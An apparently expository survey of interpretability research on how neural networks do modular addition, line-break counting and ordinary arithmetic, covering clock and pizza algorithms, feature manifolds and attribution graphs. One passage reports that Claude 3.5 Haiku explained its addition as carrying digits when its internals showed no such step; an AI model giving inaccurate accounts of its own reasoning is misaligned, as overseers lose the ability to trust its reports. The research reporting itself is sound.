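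They also measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b in the intact networks. Their score, distance irrelevance, compares the spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference to its spread over all pairs. A low score means the logit depends strongly on the difference. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

Another test compared the output's gradients with respect to the vectors for a and b. In the pizza algorithm the two points enter only through their sum, so a small change to the vector for a has the same effect as the same change to the vector for b. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the two gradients was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the other. This is much weaker evidence than the isolated circles, because with fixed attention the rest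 of the network receives little except the sum, so the gradients would be nearly equal whatever algorithm it ran.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a parameter that set how far attention could vary. As they increased it, the measurements switched fairly sharply from indicating the pizza algorithm to indicating the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at higher values. Some networks seemed to use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

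### How an MLP block doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP block and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not show how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the block does this in networks with fixed attention.

Each MLP neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, an offset that determines which angles activate it most. If we set aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's activation is max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Yip and colleagues noticed that the neuron's effect on the logit for c follows cos(wc + 2φ), which has twice the phase. In the network they studied most closely, the two phases fit this relation almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

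Adding up a large number of such neurons is like finding the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase gives the rectangle's position, and the size of its weights gives the width. The total comes close to an integral that has an exact value:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. The right-hand side contains the full angle w(a + b), although each neuron received only half of it. In the trained network, the sum over neurons differed from the true integral by 3% to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues could also prove a limit on this error without running every input, but the limit was loose, at 48% to 70%.

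If this account is right, removing every second neuron, in order of phase, should leave wider rectangles and nearly the same curve, but with a weaker signal. Removing the same number from one stretch of the circle should leave a hole and distort the answers. Ablation scores for single neurons would not show this difference.

Not every network fits this pattern as closely. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in 78 of those 100, the phases doubled reliably at every key frequency.

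They also ran into a puzzle. When they fitted both formulas to all the logits of their main network, the clock formula did better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. Yet a network with fixed attention can't multiply the two numbers in its heads. The explanation is that each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency. This adds a term to the logits proportional to

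−cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c))

For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, w(a − b) is 180 degrees and its cosine is −1, so the new term favours the right answer exactly where the pizza signal disappears. If the new term had a third of the main signal's strength (a made-up figure), the total strength would be 0.67 both for a pair of identical numbers and for 5 and 9 on the clock, and 0.33 instead of zero for numbers six hours apart.

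Zhong and colleagues had also noticed the extra circles, but thought they mattered little because the main circles got most sums right without them. The two findings are compatible. Isolating a single circle removes the doubled frequency from the embeddings, so it makes sense that the pizza formula fitted better there. But a researcher who looked only at the intact network's outputs would probably have picked the wrong algorithm.

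### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of the same abstract algorithm. They had looked like a counterexample to some researchers' hope that networks trained on the same task will end up with similar solutions, which would let explanations of one network carry over to others.

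McCracken and colleagues think the network works like the Chinese remainder theorem, with each frequency supplying a rough condition on the answer. To illustrate the theorem, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 meets both conditions. In the network, a neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch of its frequency's circle. The numbers in that stretch need not be close in the ordinary sense. On the circle with frequency 17 and modulus 59, for example, neighbours differ by 7. Each circle narrows the candidates, and with enough circles only the right answer is left.

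From this they derived a bound on how many frequencies a network should need, assuming the frequencies are random and equally weighted. For a modulus of 113, the bound implies that six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer, which scores 6, beats every wrong one by more than 0.6. A modulus ten times larger needs eight. When they trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks with a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three.

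*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, goes further and concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The researchers examined the inputs to the MLP neurons of one frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the clock network had already added the angles before the MLP, the points for all pairs (a, b) should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as they would after averaging. Neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle.

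These are separate claims, and the second is more damaging to the original account. It is hard to reconcile with the result from isolated circles, where the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the two numbers. Both results could be right, because they concern different stages of the network, but then a later step must remove the dependence on distance. The extra term that Yip and colleagues found is unlikely to fully explain that removal, because isolating a circle removes the doubled frequency from the embeddings.

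Much of what Nanda and colleagues found doesn't depend on how their disagreement with McCracken and colleagues is resolved. Their best evidence is that the network starts with a and b as points on circles and that the MLP block's output contains the point for their sum. They had less evidence about how the network computes that point from the first two. The two groups describe the same kind of neuron differently partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' activations, while McCracken and colleagues fitted theirs to the neurons' inputs.

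Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm depends on what we want to predict. From the abstract version, we can predict how many frequencies to expect in either one with a larger modulus. To predict whether a difference of 26 will weaken the signal, we have to know whether the network averages points or adds angles.

Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that we can't sensibly say whether two networks share an algorithm until we have chosen a level of abstraction. Their test compares the internal activations of many variants of each network. They tried it on transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10, using four procedures that sort the list and two that count. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that used different sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 with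 each other, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. So two algorithms can be more or less alike, rather than just the same or different.

### Why training finds waves

A network could pass the same tests in other ways, such as by storing a table of answers. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training leads to sines and cosines instead.

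The margin is the smallest amount, across all pairs of inputs, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's. Making all the weights larger can increase the margin, so margins should be compared between networks with the same total weight size. Earlier theory had shown that if training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the best solution has close to the largest possible margin. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input, every neuron of a maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency. Other solutions get every sum right without using clean waves, but their margins are smaller. The networks they trained matched the theory.

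Unlike the others, this kind of explanation covers what would have happened if training had gone differently, such as what the network would have learned without a penalty on its weights.

The theorem doesn't yet cover the transformers. It requires every frequency to appear, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP network uses a handful of frequencies instead of all of them if it has a second hidden layer or learns its own embeddings, but they don't know why. Their bound shows that a handful is enough, although the margin argument implies that using all of them would be better. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how a network with squared activations acquires its frequencies one at a time during training, but calls the precise reason they emerge an open problem.

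### An unusually easy case

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed has about 226,000 weights, over 500 times fewer than GPT-2 small, and only does modular addition. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check any claim about its behaviour on all of them. Nanda and colleagues also knew the mathematics of the task beforehand. Anyone familiar with modular arithmetic would think of circles, and once the activations looked periodic, a Fourier transform was the obvious next step. Researchers have no such theory for most things that language models do.

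The explanation still covers fewer networks than its reputation suggests. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with various attention settings and widths to perfect accuracy, and only 34% of them arranged their numbers in clean circles. The share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

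*Alternating Gradient Flows* notes that similar waves have turned up in large language models that do arithmetic. But those models also use the same weights for other tasks, and researchers can't test every prompt.

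## Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a graph of features and the geometry beneath it

Unlike the networks for modular addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from ordinary text. Some of that text, such as old emails, court rulings and source code, often has lines of a fixed width, and to predict it well, a model has to predict where the lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model does this, first as a graph of features and then as a set of curves that attention heads rotate and compare. Both descriptions cover the same computation, so we can compare them fairly directly to see what the geometry adds.

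### Counting characters without seeing the page

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which doesn't show how many characters each token has or where the margin is. One of the test prompts has lines of up to 50 characters, and its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a newline (the token that starts a new line) with a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it on the same line.

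To get both prompts right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the space left and the length of the next word. A feature attribution might give high scores to "13" and to the earlier newlines. But the character count is not in the prompt, so it can't receive a score, just as Texas couldn't in the Dallas prompt.

### Building the graph

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To build one with the method Ameisen and colleagues described earlier in 2025, researchers first train a replacement model, in which sparse features take the place of the original model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads one direction in the residual stream, activates if the signal there is strong enough, and writes to later layers. On the chosen prompt, the replacement model uses the original's attention patterns and layer-normalisation scaling factors, and error terms supply what the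 features miss.

With all of that held fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which a feature becomes active. Between one feature and the next there is only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a direct effect is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how well the direction that feature s writes, after passing through any attention heads on the way, lines up with the direction that feature t reads. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, s adds 0.6 to t's input. A full graph has too many features to read, so a program removes those with little influence on the output, whether directly or through other features.

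Gurnee and colleagues took their 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, two features for the current position are active on the word "called", one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for 45 to 65. Features on the newlines represent the width of the previous line. Together these activate "boundary detecting" features, which are active when a line is nearly full, whatever the next word is. A boundary detector and a "say aluminum" feature are the two strongest inputs to a late feature that is active only when the next word would run past the limit. This late feature, the most influential in the graph, raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

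Gurnee and colleagues went beyond the Dallas graph by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The strongest features at these positions were "the current character count is 35–50" and "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". So the head attends to the newline because the two numbers are close. The graph does not explain how the head detects that they are close, or whether it could do so for lines of 90 characters.

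### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width by about the third line. In these texts, ten features responded to the number of characters since the last newline. Each feature's response rose and then fell as the count grew. The features' ranges overlapped, so two were active for most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

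The researchers then averaged the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a twisting curve in those dimensions. The researchers call the curve a feature manifold, after the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces. It represents a single feature, the character count, as a position along the curve instead of a strength along one direction. The ten sparse features mark places on the curve, and a mixture of two or three neighbouring features gives a good approximation to the counts in between.

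A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A line would seem simpler, and a linear probe can predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. But to fit 150 counts on a line, a model must either place neighbouring counts very close together or use enormous vectors for the large ones, and layer normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. A separate dimension for each count would solve both problems but require 150 dimensions.

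The compromise explains why the features overlap as they do. Suppose we put the counts on a closed loop in five dimensions, built from a constant and two waves. (This is a simplified version of a construction in the paper.) The similarity between two counts that are an angle θ apart on the loop is

similarity = (1 + 2·cos θ + 2·cos 2θ) / 5

Identical counts have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to −0.2 at 90 degrees and rises back to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, in the model's own count vectors. They argue that ringing appears whenever many vectors have to share a few dimensions and each should resemble only its neighbours. In a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve with the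 same ringing.

Attention heads in the first two layers build most of the count. These heads attend to the last newline at the start of a line, then shift to recent tokens as the line gets longer, each at a different point. One head writes a count of about 5 to 20 while it attends to the newline, because the line can only be a few tokens long by then. After it shifts, it writes about 40, adjusted for whether the tokens it attends to are long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers raise this to 0.97.

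### Turning one curve to meet another

To find out how much room is left, the model has to compare the count with the width, which lies on a similar curve at the newline tokens. A head's query and key matrices can transform the two vectors before the head compares them. If each number were a point on a circle, with w the angle per character, the matrices could rotate the count by a fixed amount and give

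score = cos(w·(count + d − width))

The score is highest when the width exceeds the count by exactly d. The same matrices work for every width on the circle, because a rotation moves all the points by the same angle. If the numbers were stored on a straight line, a matrix could only stretch or flip it, so the score would be a multiple of count × width, which has no peak where the two match.

Gurnee and colleagues found a "boundary head" that works much like the rotating one. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is only about 0.25. They report that the head's matrices raise the maximum to nearly 1 and align each count with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

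One boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters are left on the line. The first one found gives nearly the same output for 5 as for 17. After finding it, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others, because each head's output is almost a straight line, too simple to produce the curve that represents the space left. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values in the relevant range.

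Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. Their sums therefore form a grid, and a flat boundary through the grid separates the words that fit from the words that don't. If both numbers lay along the same direction, 3 characters left and an 8-letter word would give the same sum as 8 characters left and a 3-letter word, although only the second word fits. The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. It ranks a position where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model predicted a different word.

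These are claims about causes, so the researchers changed the count while the model ran. On the aluminum prompt they replaced the activations as follows:

patched = original − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. Making this change in only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same procedure worked on the two dimensions that represent the space left. Ablating either set of dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

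### What the geometry adds

Gurnee and colleagues say that a complete list of the features, their strengths and the weights between them would describe the same computation as the geometry does, except for what the features fail to reconstruct. The list would be longer than the geometric description, and they call the extra length a "complexity tax".

But an attribution graph covers one prompt, and in this one the width is always about 50. For lines of 90 characters, other features would be active and the researchers would need another graph. The boundary head's rotation covers both widths. For Hitchcock and Woodward, the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation was to turn a background condition into a variable, as the rotation does with the width. The curve also allows finer predictions than a feature labelled "35–55", from which we can predict only roughly what a change will do. Using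 the curve, we can predict that the aluminum prompt should switch from a newline to "aluminum" at a count of about 40, since the word needs ten characters with its space and full stop.

The geometry also suggests particular failures. If we ablated every boundary head except those with the first head's offset, the model should confuse 5 remaining characters with 17 more often than with 10. From the graph alone, we would expect it only to get worse at ending lines.

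### A visual illusion

Gurnee and colleagues used their account to make the model miscount. They studied the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some behave differently in git diffs, which list changes to computer files. These heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs they attend to the characters @@. Those characters mark off a header, so it might make sense to start the count after them. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

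They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of those were programming symbols, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Symbols from code might also disrupt the prediction by making the passage look like text that doesn't wrap at a fixed width. Another experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter, @@ also misled it, and its answers depended on how much text came after the @@, as if the count had restarted there.

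Nobody would have picked @@ from token scores or from a circuit of unlabelled heads. To make this prediction, the researchers needed to know that certain heads use the newline as a starting point and what else those heads attend to, but they didn't need to know about the curve. The illusion would work just as well if the model stored its count on a straight line, so it is good evidence for the heads' roles but hardly any evidence for the geometry.

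### Why the graph had to come first

The geometric account is simpler than the graph, but the researchers learned from the graph's features which variables to look for. At the start of the project they used only probes and patching, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They didn't know to separate the two, didn't expect to find the width only on newline tokens, and began with probes that assume a straight line.

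The features were hard to interpret, though. Dozens of them looked vaguely related to newlines in ordinary examples, and their roles became clear only in the synthetic texts, where the researchers controlled the line width. One family represented how much room was left when the previous line ended. This helps predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit in that space.

The geometric method also works best when researchers already know which numerical variable they want to study. Gurnee and colleagues used only features to study the part of the computation that picks "aluminum". They did not resolve how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of more than one token.

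### Place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. On a straight track, successive place cells fire one after another, much as the features do along a line of text. They compare the boundary detectors with boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. They also note that animals, like the model, represent larger numbers less precisely. They call these parallels suggestive but imperfect.

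Count features resemble place cells mainly in their response curves. A place cell is a physical part of the brain, while a count feature is a direction learned by a second network, a crosscoder, that researchers trained to use few features at a time. The neat row of peaks in the response curves may partly result from that training. Crosscoders of three sizes gave similar peaks, although some features split according to line width, so the peaks are unlikely to be an accident of one crosscoder. They could still be an effect of the training method that all three share.

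### The count in open models

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so independent checks have to use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tests several families of models with public weights on text with 150-character lines. Most of them could do the task. Gemma 2 9B put a newline in the right place 78% of the time and Pythia 410M 64%, but no version of GPT-2 got above 20%. The largest GPT-2 has more parameters than Pythia 410M, so size can't explain the difference, and T-Tech suspects the training data.

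In the models that did well, T-Tech usually found a smooth curve, and in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B it also found hill-shaped features. The count was easiest to read in later layers than in Haiku, typically the third to sixth and in one case the eighteenth. Three dimensions usually held over 93% of the variation, while Haiku's curve needed six for 95%. A linear probe on Gemma 3 4B reached an R² of only 0.49, which is puzzling because its family predicts newlines well. All of this evidence is correlational.

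*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added causal tests on Llama 3.1 8B. At a line width of 150 characters, the model broke lines an average of 7.6 characters too early. Ablating the three main directions of the curve raised this to 22.5 characters, while ablating three random directions had no effect.

Their evidence about the exact shape is weaker. They described the curve as a helix that makes one turn in about 155 characters, suspiciously close to the 150 characters over which they had averaged. The standard method for drawing such curves, principal component analysis, tends to find waves that fit the length of the range in almost any smoothly changing data. When Todd and colleagues extended the counts to 300, the share of the variation that the helix explained fell from 69% to 18%. Ablating the three directions that defined their ideal helix also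 did little harm at widths up to 150.

They then trained the model's early layers to move each count closer to its place on the ideal helix, without training it on line breaks directly. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But training the model to make the count readable along a single direction did almost as well, with an error of 7.9, and even a helix placed in three random directions reduced the error to 10.6. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model barely helped, leaving the error at 12.9. So the training must have improved something outside the helix, and how clearly the model represents the count seems to matter more than the precise shape of the representation.

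None of these experiments tested the boundary heads. The closest evidence comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), which asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 respond to the target length, each at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end. The same heads are also active when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length. The model stores the length at each string's closing mark, and patching in activations at those marks from a prompt with shorter strings made it predict an early end to the next string.

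In these heads, positions and target lengths lie on similar curves. The curves line up best where position and target match, with the same ringing as in Haiku. One head has an offset, so it responds some distance before the target. A probe built from the heads' output was also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though the researchers picked these examples by hand. They found the heads by patching, without a feature graph. But two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, and they already knew to look for position and target length as separate quantities.

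## Ordinary addition in language models: three accounts of one skill

Unlike the small transformers trained only on modular addition, general-purpose language models learn to add while learning many other things. Three research groups have described how these models add. All three descriptions explain more than a circuit does, but it isn't obvious that they agree. One describes rotating points, another a large collection of simple rules, and the third two calculations that run in parallel. The sum 36 + 59 shows how they differ.

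### The circuit they share

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. Because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, the choice of models can't explain why they disagree, though it might explain differences from the third account, of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, small numbers are single tokens, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

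The two groups found much the same circuit. A few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads produce 84% of the effect of all the heads, and 11 of the 28 MLP blocks produce 95% of the effect of all the blocks. The circuit lets us predict that ablating one of those blocks will hurt addition, but not which sums the model will get wrong or what wrong answers it will give.

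### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model represents a single number. They found that GPT-J's activations for a number a fit a combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first is a straight line, and the rest are four circles, each repeating after T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

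To test it, they patched in the point on the fitted helix instead of the number's real activation. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

They think the models add with the clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle. For 36 + 59 it would work like this:

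| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or close to it |

In GPT-J, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the point for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the blocks combine the points for the two numbers into one. They suspect that the blocks use the trigonometric identities behind the clock algorithm, but they have good evidence only for the start and end of the rotation. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

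### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues looked at the MLP neurons one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic. When they plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, they often found that it followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the other types of rule, which concern remainders, digit patterns, pairs of equal numbers and small sets of answers to divisions. A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

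Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a store of memorised answers. If they are right, a model answers 36 + 59 with 95 because many separate rules favour that number. As an invented example, one neuron might make every number from 90 to 110 more likely, another every multiple of 5, and another every odd number. None of these rules computes the sum, but 95 gets the most support across all the model's rules.

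They tested this by ablation. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons whose rules fit a particular prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not.

The rules were much less useful for explaining the model's mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed prompts, but nobody could work that out from the rules alone. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by what people can recognise, which may not be how the model divides up the task.

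### Two paths, and a story about carrying

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two paths. On the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the precise path, features for the last digits activate a "lookup table" feature for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

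The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Nobody would have guessed from a circuit of unlabelled parts that a part used for sums would change a date in a citation, or what the new date would be.

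Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph has no such step, and a new graph, made with the question in conversational form, showed the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes, picking up the explanations from its training text.

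Both methods give 95, but they would respond differently to some interventions. Suppose we replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 1 + 3, which ends in 4 and leaves nothing to carry. A model that carried digits should answer 84, because 3 tens and 5 tens make 8 tens. A model with two parallel paths should answer 94, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 4. The swap from 1995 to 1998 can't distinguish between the two methods, since 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

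### Errors that fit every account

When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum, the number is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. People who forget to carry also end up 10 too low. If GPT-J made that mistake, its answers should be 10 too low more often when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant evidence of this.

The circles explain the errors better. If all four counted equally, the right answer would score 4. A number 10 away would score 3.81, because three of the four circles cannot tell the two apart, while a number 1 away would score only 1.12. Mistakes of 10 should therefore be the most common. (A number 100 away would also score 4, so the model needs the line or something else to rule it out.)

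The other accounts lead us to expect the same mistakes. If the rough path in a model like Haiku went wrong while the precise path worked, the answer would be off by a multiple of 10. In a bag of heuristics with many rules about remainders, the wrong answers most likely to replace 95 would be 85 and 105, which satisfy most of the same rules. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, but this pattern of errors is evidence only against carrying.

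All three accounts remain plausible because each treats the last digit and the rough size of the answer at least partly separately. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 hold the same information as Haiku's precise path, and the line and the largest circle hold the same information as its rough path. This shared claim explains why errors of 10 are common, which the circuit does not. The published errors don't show whether the model adds by rotation, lookup or voting, so a feature-level account can explain more than a circuit and still go beyond its evidence.

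### Rules that add up to a circle

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on arithmetic as split into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. The best evidence that both could be right comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then turns 14 into February. When the researchers patched activations from this question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. The model also represents the months on a circle, and anyone relying on that alone would have wrongly predicted that it moves six places round the circle.

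The adding depends heavily on 28 neurons in one MLP block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with that period. (Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had no circles for 20 and 50, which may be part of the reason it fitted Llama less well.)

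Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, as in 36 + 59. But the outputs of neurons with the same period add as vectors, and the total points to the sum's position on the circle. The bag of heuristics could therefore describe individually the same neurons that the helix describes together. Yip and colleagues had found something similar in the small networks with fixed attention, where many simple neurons add up to a smooth wave.

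Some of the neurons resemble Haiku's lookup features. On questions about hours, one neuron is active when the starting time is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, like a single entry in an addition table. But on ordinary sums, all 28 neurons respond to mixtures of the two numbers.

A side effect of the patching provides more specific evidence for the circles. When Feucht and colleagues patched in "six months after August", the probability of 114 rose as well as that of 14. The two numbers are at the same point on each of these circles because all the periods divide 100. A rule for sums near 14 would not explain the increase for 114.

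The circles do not fully explain how the model adds. The researchers had to use ten times the normal strength to steer the model's answers with them, and may have missed neurons with longer periods. The individual neurons also have other possible explanations. Based on a small study of Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one decimal digit. A neuron that activates for sums that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 could be a separate rule, a piece of a circle or part of a circuit for the last digit.

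### Different models, different methods

Some models do seem to add differently. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) searched both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B for a small set of directions in which swapping activations between two prompts also swaps the answers. The 11 directions that best matched the circles had 84% of the full set's effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma.

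Unlike Llama, which writes small numbers whole, Gemma writes one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma still represents the whole number before writing anything, rather than working out the 9 of 95 first and the 5 afterwards. They replaced the represented number with another that has the same first digit, such as 95 with 92, in directions that have almost no influence on the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed as predicted in 77.6% of cases.

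Finding a helix in a new model would therefore not show that it uses the clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can organise them for use in fundamentally different ways. When researchers train a model on addition from scratch, whether it develops circular representations depends on how they split numbers into tokens.

Number features also don't guarantee a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) found that, in a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained further on arithmetic, the last digit of each number could be read from the activations, but the last digit of the sum could hardly be read. Training that improved the model's representations did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

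Sun and Toneva's similarity test could help show whether GPT-J and Llama add in the same way, because it doesn't require knowing either model's algorithm. On the Mary-and-John task, the average similarity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

### A decisive test

A fair test would apply all three accounts to one model and have their supporters write down predictions before anyone intervened. The most useful sums are those for which the accounts predict different results. For example, 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 both make 95, but from different last digits. Researchers could find the neurons most active for sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, and ablate them. If the model looks up pairs of digits, it should get 36 + 59 wrong but still get 37 + 58 right. If those neurons respond to the angle that represents the completed sum on a circle, accuracy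 should fall about equally on both sums. If the model uses many independent rules, the drop in accuracy on each sum should depend on how many of the rules for that sum the researchers removed.

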